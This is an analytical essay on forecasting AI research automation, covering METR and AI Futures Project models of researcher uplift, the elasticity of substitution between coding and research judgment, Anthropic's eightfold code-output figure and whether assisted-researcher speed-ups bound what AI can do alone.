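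Davidson used an earlier method's estimate of the compute needed to train a human brain as the compute needed to train an AI that could do everything. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and forecast how much *effective compute* (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would have to grow between AI that could do 20% of the tasks and AI that could do all of them. In his model, the share of tasks that AI could do and the compute for running AI and experiments determined the speed of research during that growth.

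The size of that gap determines how long AI assists researchers before it replaces them. If the gap is small, AI goes from doing a fifth of research to doing all of it soon after. With Davidson's settings, the framework predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same framework gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project no longer uses the brain as its benchmark because it thinks trends in what AI systems can do are now better evidence.

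Kwa's model for METR bridges the gap with a curve that starts from present-day uplift. He assumes that f follows a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

f = 1/(1 + (E½/E)^v)

Here E is effective compute, E½ is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how steep the curve is. In this model, parallel uplift equals 1/(1 − f), so a measured uplift determines f, the share of tasks AI can do in place of researchers. METR puts f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which implies an uplift between 1.33 and 2.

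Even a perfect measurement of today's uplift would fix only the starting point. The lab with an uplift of 1.5 has an f of one third. For f to reach 99%, where uplift would be 100, effective compute must grow by a factor of about e^(5.3/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the required growth is between 2,800-fold and more than 4 billion-fold. At his starting rates, with software becoming 5 times as efficient each year and compute growing 2.6-fold, that would take from three to nearly nine years, before counting any acceleration from the automation itself.

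Kwa uses a logistic curve because it is the simplest function that stays between 0 and 1, and because its upper part matches his intuition that, once AI does more than half of the work, each further step in capability will automate a constant fraction of what is left. He can't easily test this against past data because AI automated very little research before 2025. He suggests that researchers could estimate v from several uplift studies over time, which is true as long as the curve has the right shape.

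To keep the model conservative, he never lets the automated fraction, f, reach 1, so the model never describes a lab without people. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032, but even then, removing the last human researchers would stop research in the model.

### How the AI Futures Project gets from assisted coding to automated coding

The AI Futures Project's model does allow f to reach 100%. It has 33 parameters, compared with eight in Kwa's model, and separates coding from research judgment. The December 2025 version modeled the path from present-day AI to full automation of coding as follows.

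1. The forecasters took METR's measurements of time horizons, which express an AI system's ability as the length of task, in skilled human time, that it can complete. They extrapolated the trend, and allowed it to speed up, until it reached a horizon that they guessed would be long enough to do all of a lab's coding.
2. That gave them the effective compute at which an "Automated Coder" arrives. They define this as an AI that would be as productive by itself, if a lab had it today, as the lab's human coders would be without any AI.
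3. They drew a logistic curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. They made it pass through the Automated Coder point at one end and fit their estimate of present-day uplift at the other. Their median estimate was that having AI at the start of 2026 was like having 1.6 times as many software engineers.
4. They added human and AI labor together within each task and combined the tasks as complements.

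The last step uses a formula that falls between the extra-workers and fixed-proportions formulas. Suppose 100 people do two thirds of the coding tasks, and AI labor worth 50 people does the remaining third. The uplift is 1.5, as before. With the project's default setting for how well tasks substitute for one another (ρ = −2, or σ = 1/3), ten times as much AI labor on the same tasks raises the uplift to 1.83. The uplift would stay at 1.5 with fixed proportions and rise to 6 with extra workers.

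The curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI does every coding task at some finite level of capability. The project chose a limit above 100% because a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would always leave some important coding that people do better, which it considers unrealistic. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The disagreement is over a small part of the curve, far above any uplift that a study has measured, but that part determines whether the model ever contains an AI that replaces its coders.

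The choice of formula also strongly affects when AI counts as an Automated Coder, which requires AI alone to match the people alone. If AI were extra workers, this would happen when A equals H, at a parallel uplift of 2. With L = H/(1 − f) and f always below 1, it would never happen. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's full model, it happens at a coding uplift of 32. The uplift is so high because AI becomes extremely productive at most coding tasks well before it can do the hardest ones, which people do until then.

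The forecast depends heavily on what happens between now and full automation. The project's earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, assumed that an AI halfway to the coding milestone in orders of magnitude of effective compute was also halfway in the logarithm of uplift. If uplift were 2 today and 32 at the milestone, it would be 8 at the halfway point. In the December model, automation before the milestone sped up progress less, partly because uplift was much lower in between and partly because the old model had not properly accounted for software improvements becoming harder to find. Together these changes delayed the median forecast by about two years.

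### Extrapolating uplift itself

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons if there were good data. Eight months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made extrapolating coding uplift their preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody had produced the regular, high-quality studies Kokotajlo had hoped for, but the three forecasters thought it was clearer what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would have.

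Their simple version has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's medians were a present-day coding uplift of 2, a five-month doubling time for "uplift minus 1", and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1 means AI provides no benefit.

Going from 2 to 20 means that the excess over 1 grows from 1 to 19. That is about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Keeping the other inputs fixed and changing only today's uplift gives:

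| Coding uplift today | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 |
| 1.2 | 33 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 4 | 13 |

The first two values are the ends of the range that the AI Futures Project takes from METR's successor trial, and Kokotajlo treats the lowest as roughly a lower bound. The last is the average from Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo chose 2 after also considering Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for the uplift to AI research labor as a whole. Using the survey average instead of a trial value moves the forecast by 20 to 31 months.

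The doubling time rests on weaker evidence. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that its excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters raised the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in capabilities, and Kokotajlo raised it again to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The two survey figures aren't very comparable. The earlier one is a median among people Anthropic selected because they used Claude Code heavily, while the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey.

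The forecasters accept that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but reply that this would distort the trend only if the bias had grown considerably. There is good reason to think the bias grows, because estimates based on people's current tasks increasingly overstate the gain in value as AI improves. Between the two cases in METR's example of documents and pull requests, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles twice for new tasks, but doubles only about 1.6 times for value.

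The uplift of 20 is not based on data on assisted workers. It is the full model's 32, reduced because the model ignores the possibility that AI could do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. The 32 is itself an output of the full model, and follows from the assumed automation curve and the way tasks combine. If the right uplift were 200, the 21 months in the example would become 38. If AI were like extra workers, the right uplift would be 2, and Kokotajlo's median for the present would already have reached that.

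A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post raised the basic objection that a multiplier, however large, still gives zero when multiplied by zero coders. The reader argued that showing AI can work without coders requires evidence of it doing so, and that this evidence should count for much more than any speed-up. Someone defended the method in a reply, on the grounds that AI is taking over coding gradually. Uplift rises as AI does more of the work, so it can indicate how close AI is to doing all of it.

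The reader suggested that managers might stop needing coders well before uplift reached 32, or that the best coders might go far beyond 32 while managers still needed them. This is correct under L = m·H, where m does not measure what AI can do without people. The reply assumes that the automated share of tasks rises, in which case higher uplift does mean that less work remains for people. It therefore depends on AI continuing to take over the remaining tasks, including those that people currently do to make AI useful, such as planning a component and setting up the code for it.

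### Where research judgment comes in

An Automated Coder still needs researchers to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The AI Futures Project calls skill at these decisions *research taste* and treats it as a multiplier on the value of each experiment. In its model, coding labor and experiment compute determine how many experiments a lab completes, and multiplying that number by research taste gives research effort. Research effort improves software, which increases effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and research taste.

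In the model, AI takes over judgment mainly by replacing researchers rather than assisting them. The forecasters place people and AI systems on a single scale of research taste. Eli Lifland's median estimate in August was that the best researchers choose experiments about four times as valuable as those of a typical researcher at the same lab. The AI's position on the scale rises with effective compute, and AI replaces each researcher whose taste is worse than its own. The lab's average taste rises slowly at first, while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, and then faster. When AI matches the best human researcher, it counts as a "Superhuman AI Researcher", and research in the model no longer requires people.

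The crucial number is the rate at which AI climbs this scale. The forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures, assuming that judgment would behave like those other abilities. By August they had more direct evidence from preliminary tests, in which P-Zero Research found that the model Opus 5 had research taste on a par with expert humans, and Lifland raised his estimate of the rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3. The tests used tasks with verifiable answers, where AI judgment may be strongest. Agrawal and colleagues would expect it to be weakest where data are sparse.

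Because the model puts people and AI on one scale, it also rules out their making better choices together than either would alone. In this model, AI replaces every researcher it outperforms and no others.

### When the forecast missed

METR's October assessment of progress at Anthropic soon provided a test of the model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the assessment to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that companies don't deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

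The 1.7 figure refers to the pace of overall AI progress, not the coding uplift that anchored the August forecast. Lifland and colleagues point out that making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. They therefore looked only at the existing model's simulated futures in which AI sped up progress by that much in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

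The filtered simulations give such early dates mainly because AI has good research taste in them. In the median case, it had already reached that of a typical researcher by September 2026. Nobody observed this at Anthropic. The simulations match the fast progress by giving AI good research taste, and that taste then leads to the prediction that AI will soon manage without people. If assisted researchers had become faster for some other reason, such as better ways of directing large numbers of coding agents, the same 1.7 would be much weaker evidence about a lab without researchers. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for why their model had been wrong, but could not reach a strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

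## Can a measured speed-up show how well one research task substitutes for another?

A model that divides research into tasks needs a value of σ for those tasks, and forecasters have mostly guessed it or borrowed it from studies of the wider economy. Data on researchers who use AI look like a better source, but the overall speed-up depends on how much AI speeds up each task as well as on σ. For example, AI seems to help more with coding than with judging results. If researchers then get much more done overall, that would suggest coding and judging are good substitutes. A small overall gain could mean either that they are complements or that AI doesn't speed up coding very much.

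### One uplift, four possible labs

Suppose that, before AI, researchers spend a share β of their time coding and the rest on everything else, such as planning experiments and judging results. AI then multiplies the code they produce per hour by g and doesn't change the speed of their other work. If they divide their time as well as possible both before and after, the CES formula gives a researcher uplift of

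U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and the other work. At σ = 1 the formula becomes U = g^β. The table takes β to be one half.

| σ | Coding speed-up that gives an uplift of 1.5 | Uplift if coding becomes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 50.5 |

A measured uplift of 1.5 fits every row, but the rows lead to forecasts that differ about 25-fold once coding is nearly free.

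If β is known, measuring both g and U would leave σ as the only unknown. But the measurements would have to be extremely precise. When coding is 2.25 times faster, U is 1.44 if σ is 0.5 and 1.50 if σ is 1, a difference of 4%. The confidence intervals in METR's trials were tens of percentage points wide.

A mistake about β is just as damaging. A coding speed-up of 2.25 gives an uplift of 1.5 if coding takes 50% of the time and σ is 1, but also if coding takes 40% and σ is 2. At a coding speed-up of 100, the uplift would be 10 in the first case and about 41 in the second.

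### Why small speed-ups reveal so little

In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total productivity by the size of the gain times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry with sales worth 4% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, total productivity rises by 0.04%. This effect doesn't depend on how easily other goods could replace what the industry makes.

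Applied to a researcher, Hulten's theorem weights a task's speed-up by its share of working time instead of by sales. If coding takes half the day and becomes 10% faster, the theorem predicts about 5% more output. The exact formula gives 4.8% when the elasticity of substitution σ is 0 and 5.0% when it is 2.

The theorem holds only for small changes, as Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, emphasize. They point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. By Hulten's theorem, equal shocks to the two should do equal harm, yet a large fall in electricity production would surely be much worse. Their remedy is to add a second-order term. For the researcher it gives

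ln U ≈ β·ln g + ½·β(1−β)(σ−1)(ln g)²

Only the part added to Hulten's β·ln g depends on σ, and it also contains the square of ln g, which is tiny when g is close to 1. At σ = 1 the added part is zero, and Hulten's result is exact for changes of any size. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that effects of this kind raised the damage from the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

Even the corrected formula fails when the change is big enough. At σ = 0 and a coding speed-up of 100, the true uplift is 2, but the formula gives 0.7, which would mean that very fast coding made researchers less productive.

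The choice of σ can greatly change the estimated productivity gain, even when AI affects only a small part of the work. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages, and that it makes these tasks five times faster. They multiplied 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5, which amounts to assuming σ = 1. With the same inputs, the gain would be about 10% at σ = 0 and 44% at σ = 2.

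Another reason METR thinks the estimate is probably too high is that the fivefold speed-up comes from requests people chose to bring to Claude, and each request is only part of a broad category of work. Claude may translate one paragraph five times faster without speeding up all of an interpreter's work that much.

Even an exact value of σ would not determine how much a lab gains, because the gain also depends on whether people can move to different work. Baqaee and Farhi compare economies where labor moves freely between industries with ones where it cannot move. In a lab where σ is 0.5 and coding becomes 100 times faster, the uplift is 3.3 if researchers can spend the saved hours on other work. If half the staff are coders who can do nothing else, Baqaee and Farhi's formulas give an uplift of just under 2.

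### Two explanations for a change in how people spend their time

Researchers' time logs are more informative than their total output about σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other tasks. If researchers divide their time optimally, a coding speed-up of g multiplies the ratio of coding time to other time by g^(σ−1). With a speed-up of 2.25, a coding share of 50% falls to 40% if σ is 0.5 and rises to 69% if σ is 2, a difference that could be detected in a time log.

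A measured speed-up can show how well one research task substitutes for another only if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the work, or if somebody has measured by how much it does. Otherwise, the researcher's time log has the same problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified in economic data in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change*. They proved that even complete market data on a country over time, including what it produces and what labor and capital earn, can't separate how easily capital replaces labor (the elasticity of substitution) from whether new technology has raised the productivity of one more than the other (the bias of technical change). The same data could have come from an economy with any other elasticity, provided that the bias was different too.

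Suppose a lab's researchers have an uplift of 1.5 and the share of their time spent coding has fallen from one half to one third. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, is 0, AI has made coding 2.25 times as fast and other work 1.125 times as fast. If σ is 2, AI has not sped up coding but has made other work twice as fast. The uplift and time shares are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out which work AI sped up.

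McAdam, Willman and Leon-Ledesma are more optimistic. In *Identifying the elasticity of substitution with biased technical change*, they tested a method on simulated data and found conditions in which it could recover both the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital and the bias of technical change. The method estimates a production function together with equations for what labor and capital earn, and assumes that the productivity of each follows a particular kind of smooth path.

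Identification has been harder with real data. Stewart and Li's *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* applied a model of this type to Canadian accounts from 1961 to 2012, which a single agency had compiled consistently. It found several competing solutions and could not determine the elasticity or the biases. Labs have had capable coding agents for only a couple of years, so time series from a lab are unlikely to do better without outside evidence on what AI speeds up.

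### Eight times as much code

The most ambitious attempt to get around these problems uses a number that companies record automatically. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The document gives the comparison period as 2021–2025 in one place, but code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any baseline within those years gives the same result.

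Anthropic warns that the figure of 8 almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In July 2026, Kwa asked what the figure would imply if every new line were worth as much as an old one and AI helped only with code.

Let M be the factor by which code per person has grown, and s the share of time that people spend coding once they have AI. Code output is speed multiplied by time, so

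M = g·s/β

People who divide their time optimally choose

s = β·g^(σ−1) / [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]

The expression in square brackets is the one in the formula for U, where it equals U^(σ−1). Therefore s/β = g^(σ−1)/U^(σ−1), and putting this into the equation for M gives

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Kwa sets M to 8 and β to 0.5. This leaves two equations with three unknowns, g, U and σ, so he tries different values of σ and solves for g and U at each one.

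| σ | Researcher uplift (U) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Coding speed-up (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 3.5% | about 114 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 17% | 23.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 32% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 50% | 8.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 70% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 83% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3.07 | 95% | 4.2 |

As σ rises from 0.5 to 2, the implied coding speed-up falls by almost a factor of five, but the uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 because two effects of σ nearly cancel. When coding can easily substitute for other work, a given coding speed-up produces more uplift. But people also spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain eight times as much code.

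Near σ = 1, each unit increase in σ changes ln U by approximately

β(1−β)·[(ln M)²/2 − ln M]

The squared term represents the greater value of a given speed-up, and the subtracted term represents the smaller speed-up that the data imply. They cancel when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 is very close to that, which Kwa calls a coincidence.

If he had instead known that coding was 8 times faster, the uplift could have been anything from 2.2 (at σ = 0.5) to 4.5 (at σ = 2). He therefore recommends estimating uplift from code output rather than coding speed, because output also reflects people's decisions about how much coding is worth doing.

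The advantage shrinks as output moves away from 7.4 times the baseline. If Anthropic's staff produced 30 times the baseline amount of code, the same range of σ would give uplifts from 3.5 to 8.5. Kwa notes that a simple exponential trend puts output above 10 times the baseline by the end of June 2026.

### Can coding and other research be strong complements?

The 8x figure gives a good estimate of U because U hardly depends on σ. For the same reason, we can't infer σ from U. The other two columns of the table are more useful for estimating σ.

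At σ = 0, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double the other work by spending their whole day on it, so they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code is therefore impossible. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold increase is possible but strange, because coding would have to be about 114 times faster and take up only 3.5% of researchers' time.

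Kwa thinks it reasonable to believe that coding at Anthropic is less than 23 times faster and that people still spend more than 17% of their time on it. Either belief implies that σ is at least 0.5, which would rule out strong complements.

Once M and β are fixed, the equation M = g·s/β makes the coding share determine the speed-up, so a belief about one is also a belief about the other. A coding share of 17% corresponds to a speed-up of about 23. The limit on σ therefore depends on one informed guess about how much of their day Anthropic's staff spend coding.

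Measuring the share of time staff spend coding would replace the guess with an estimate of σ. If they now spent 40% of their time coding, coding would be 10 times faster and σ would be about 0.8. If they spent 60%, coding would be 6.7 times faster and σ would be about 1.2. Kwa suggests collecting this data.

All of this depends on his assumption that AI doesn't speed up other work, the kind of outside assumption that Diamond and colleagues showed to be necessary. He makes it to keep the uplift estimate low. If AI also made other work 1.3 times faster, the estimate at σ = 1 would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

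He takes the median answer of 4 in Anthropic's staff survey as a hint that AI helps with more than code. That doesn't follow if people were thinking about how long their current work would take without AI. Someone who codes for four hours at eight times the old speed and does other work for four hours would need 36 hours without AI, 4.5 times as long, although the uplift in this model is only 2.83. Anthropic did ask about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, but it concedes that many may not have thought carefully about the definition.

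### Routine code and important code

AI may well help more with a throwaway script than with the code for a large training run, where a mistake is expensive. Kwa allows for this in a second version of his model, which divides coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and treats the two as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In this version, AI speeds up high-stakes coding only a third as much on a logarithmic scale, so if low-stakes coding becomes 8 times as fast, high-stakes coding becomes twice as fast.

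Let α be the share of coding time that went to low-stakes code before AI. The total number of lines still rises 8-fold.

| α | Researcher uplift (U) | Speed-up on high-stakes code | Speed-up on low-stakes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.33 | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.49 | 2.8 | 22.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.66 | 3.6 | 44.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.08 | 5.2 | about 139 |

When α is 0.5, people write about 12 times as much low-stakes code as before and 4 times as much high-stakes code. Because the two kinds of code are complements, their combined value rises only about 6.2-fold, while the line count rises 8-fold. Coding is half of the work, so the uplift is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49.

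Kwa rejects values of α below 0.3 because they would require low-stakes coding to be more than 45 times faster. He also rejects values above 0.9 because researchers at a leading lab surely spent more than a tenth of their coding time on things like code review and large experiments. The remaining values give an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66.

This version is less robust than the simple one. Varying the elasticity between the two kinds of code from 0.5 to 2 changes the uplift by 11% in either direction when α is 0.9, and by 17% when α is 0.3. This version also assumes that the elasticity between coding and other work is 1, so it cannot help estimate that elasticity.

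### How much of the extra code counts?

The result that uplift exceeds 2 has less room for error than it appears from the tables. In the simple model with σ = 1, uplift U is the square root of M, so it drops to 2 when M is 4. M would fall that far if, for any reason, the new code were worth half as much per line as the old.

Wordiness could account for most of that. Kwa's central figure from METR's 2025 trial is that wordiness inflates line counts by a factor of 1.83. If the same is true of Anthropic's line count, only 4.4 times as much real code is being written, and his model with two kinds of code gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

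His best reply is that most of the growth in code per person at Anthropic after 2025 should be added functionality, because AI already wrote most of the code by the end of that year and he sees little sign that newer models are much wordier. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after that. Even if padding explained the whole rise to 2.5, there would still be 3.2 times as much real code as at baseline, which gives an uplift of 1.8 at σ = 1.

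That reply is fairly convincing for the period he considers, but it depends on people's habits staying the same. As he admits, researchers who produce far more code may no longer have time to read it, and unread code can become bloated.

Code can also be concise and still do little for research. Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Fewer errors help customers, but that estimate is a poor guide to how much the fixes contributed to AI research.

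As Kwa notes, the CES formula already allows for some of this, since each additional line of code is worth less when other work hasn't increased as much. The formula would overstate uplift only if people wrote even more of this code than it predicts.

Who counts as a contributor could also distort the average. Anthropic divides by the number of people who have added any code in the past twelve months. If salespeople have started to write small amounts, they pull the average down, and the gain for engineers is larger than it appears. If occasional contributors have stopped, the average goes up without anybody becoming more productive. Kwa thinks a big effect of this sort is unlikely.

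The mix of jobs seems a more serious concern, because the figure is an average for a company that also builds products. Suppose half the contributors are product engineers who now write 13 times as much code, and half are researchers who write 3 times as much. If the two groups used to write equal amounts, the average increase is 8 times, but the researchers' uplift at σ = 1 is only 1.7. Kwa accepts that Anthropic's research would have sped up less if the gains were concentrated outside research.

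His estimate depends much more on the assumed coding share before AI than on σ. He chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. At σ = 1, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9, and a share of 70% gives 4.3. If the share is below one third, the uplift is less than 2 even if every line of code is as good as before.

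### What if people code too much?

The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. If they do, the large amount of code they still write must be worth writing. But people may also write code because directing an agent is fun, because managers encourage it, or because they believe that AI helps more than it does. METR adds that people may use AI today partly to learn how to use it, which would make their current choices a poor guide to current value.

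Suppose that σ is 0.5 and coding has become 8 times faster. Researchers would do best to cut coding from 50% of their time to 26%, for an uplift of 2.2. If they instead keep coding for half their time because they enjoy it, they produce 8 times as much code, but their uplift is only 1.8. An outsider who applied Kwa's method to that increase in code and the unchanged coding share would wrongly conclude that σ was 1 and the uplift 2.8.

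So the same facts support two readings. Someone who trusts researchers to spend their time well will infer that code substitutes fairly easily for other work, while someone who already believes that judgment is a hard bottleneck will infer that the researchers are writing too much code. More precise line counts can't settle this disagreement, because it is about the value of the code.

Kwa expects misallocated time to matter less than changes in the real value of code. He points out that the misjudgments in the 2025 trial were partly due to inexperience with AI, whereas Anthropic's staff are experienced with it. He also expects the problem to grow as uplift increases, while wordiness should stay closer to a constant factor.

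### Nate Rush's objection

Kwa presents his conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, a co-author of the 2025 trial, accepts that an individual researcher could plausibly have an uplift of 2, but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure.

Rush guesses that AI code may be 1.5 times as wordy, and that about half of what remains after correcting for this may have very little value. Together, these adjustments cut the increase from 8-fold to about 2.7-fold. He also takes the question of who is included in the average more seriously than Kwa does.

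With 2.7 times as much real code, the simple model gives an uplift of 1.8 at σ = 0.5, 1.6 at σ = 1 and 1.5 at σ = 2. The lower limit on σ weakens even more. People who spend 17% of their time coding would need a speed-up of only about 8 to produce that much code, so σ could be as low as 0.23 and the tasks could again be strong complements.

Kwa considers each correction plausible but replies that the uplift would fall below 2 only if one or more of them were very large and AI helped little with other work. His central estimate is about 2.5. Rush seems to be right about the size of the effects, since two fairly ordinary corrections multiplied together are enough to bring the uplift below 2. Kwa's point about other work is stronger, because AI almost certainly speeds up some of it.

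Anthropic's statement that AI had not come close to doubling the company's pace of progress doesn't decide between them, because that pace also depends on compute. Even when METR examined Anthropic's confidential data in October, it found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

An uplift of around 2 therefore looks reasonable for mid-2026, though values from 1.5 to 3 are hard to rule out. The evidence about σ is weaker. The code figure is evidence against fixed proportions, unless the real increase in code is less than twofold or people are writing far more code than research needs. But it doesn't establish that σ is at least 0.5.

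### An elasticity between two kinds of human work

Even a perfect estimate of this σ would only describe how coding substitutes for other research work when people do both, not the elasticity of substitution between people and AI. In Kwa's production function, people supply all of the time, and AI only multiplies their coding speed.

Two labs could therefore match on every number in his table even if one lab's agents could finish a project unattended and the other's stopped whenever their users stepped away. Both labs would have the same code count per person and the same estimate of σ.

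Under certain conditions, the elasticity between people and AI in Tadepalli's model equals the elasticity between tasks. Someone who accepted those conditions could use a lower limit of 0.5 to rule out much of Tadepalli's range of 0 to 0.83, but with Rush's corrections, most of that range would remain.

An elasticity of substitution also depends on how the work is divided. Baqaee and Farhi note that whole industries tend to be complements, while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. Kwa's limit applies to substitution between coding and everything else, so it neither supports nor contradicts the AI Futures Project's default value of one third, which applies to substitution between coding tasks.

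## Does the speed-up of assisted researchers limit what AI could do alone?

A researcher with an AI agent can always hand it the whole job and accept the result. A person who uses AI well should therefore never do worse on a project than the AI would have done alone. If so, a measured speed-up is also an upper limit on what AI can do without people.

Let T₀ be the time a person takes to finish a project without AI, T₁ the time the same person takes with AI, and T₂ the time the AI takes alone, using the same compute and meeting the same standard. If people can hand over the whole job and always choose the quickest option, T₁ is at most T₂. It follows that

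T₀/T₂ ≤ T₀/T₁ = U

where U is the uplift on that one project. If U is 2, which is roughly what Kwa infers for Anthropic's researchers, AI alone is at most twice as fast as a person without AI.

Sometimes AI alone can do as well as a person assisted by it. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a post about AI forecasts, compares a calculator with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. A calculator makes a person much better at arithmetic, but a person with AlphaGo can't do better than play the moves it suggests.

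### When people don't hand over the job

The argument assumes that people know when to hand over the work. The developers in METR's 2025 trial evidently didn't, since AI slowed them down even though they were free to ignore it on every task. Their U was about 0.84, so the argument would imply that AI alone was at most 0.84 times as fast as they were without it. That may well have been true in early 2025, but the trial can't show it, because people who use AI when it slows them down may also fail to hand over work that AI would do faster alone.

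Researchers may also override the AI's good work. A Go player who replaces every tenth AlphaGo move with their own will probably do worse than AlphaGo. Similarly, when a researcher rewrites sound code because it looks unfamiliar, the measured U is lower than what the AI could have achieved alone.

The limit can fail when a researcher has to check the AI's work. Suppose a coding job takes ten hours by hand, the AI does it in two, and a researcher spends three hours checking the code. U is 2, but the AI alone was five times as fast as a person. If the researcher found errors, the AI hadn't met the standard after two hours, so the limit still holds. If the code was fine, the AI exceeded the limit, because the checking lowered U without improving the code.

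The limit also becomes useless if a study counts only the time a person is active. Someone who spends ten minutes describing a ten-hour job to an agent has an uplift of 60, even if the agent then takes 20 hours. The AI alone is half as fast as a person, far below the limit of 60.

### A good assistant may finish nothing

There is no matching lower limit. An AI can save people a lot of time and still almost never complete a project without them.

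*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps that must all be completed. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, called a chain, with the person checking only the final output. The checked step counts as augmented and the earlier ones as automated, so a single request can contain both. Checking takes the same attention however long the chain is, so longer chains save attention, but they are more likely to go wrong.

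Suppose a job has ten steps that each take an hour by hand. AI does a chain of consecutive steps, and a person then spends half an hour checking the chain, whatever its length. If the chain fails, AI repeats it until it passes, and AI's running time doesn't count. If AI gets each step right with probability p, a chain of n steps takes an average of 0.5/pⁿ human hours. The table assumes that the person picks the best chain lengths.

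| Chance that AI gets a step right | Human hours for the job | Uplift | Chance that AI gets all ten steps right in one unchecked attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 18 | 90% |

An AI that doubles a person's speed would finish this job alone about once in 35 attempts. One that multiplies it by 7 would still fail about two times in three, and nobody would know which attempts had worked without a person to check them.

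### Copies need no attention unless somebody supervises them

The upper limit applies to one project. A lab has many, and it can run many copies of an AI at once.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, show how much difference this makes. In their model, people take on problems of varying difficulty, and somebody with knowledge z can solve a share z of them. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver". Each question takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer, so one solver can support

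n = 1/[h(1−z)]

workers. Ide and Talamàs then add two kinds of AI. Autonomous AI can take on problems by itself, like a co-worker, or give advice. Non-autonomous AI can only give advice, so it is a co-pilot.

If a researcher can solve 90% of problems and an AI can solve 85%, all of which she can also solve, then the AI is useless to her as a co-pilot and her uplift is exactly 1. As a co-worker, one copy of the AI does 94% as much work as she does, which is within the limit set by her uplift. But a thousand copies do the work of about 940 such researchers, and measuring her uplift would not have suggested this.

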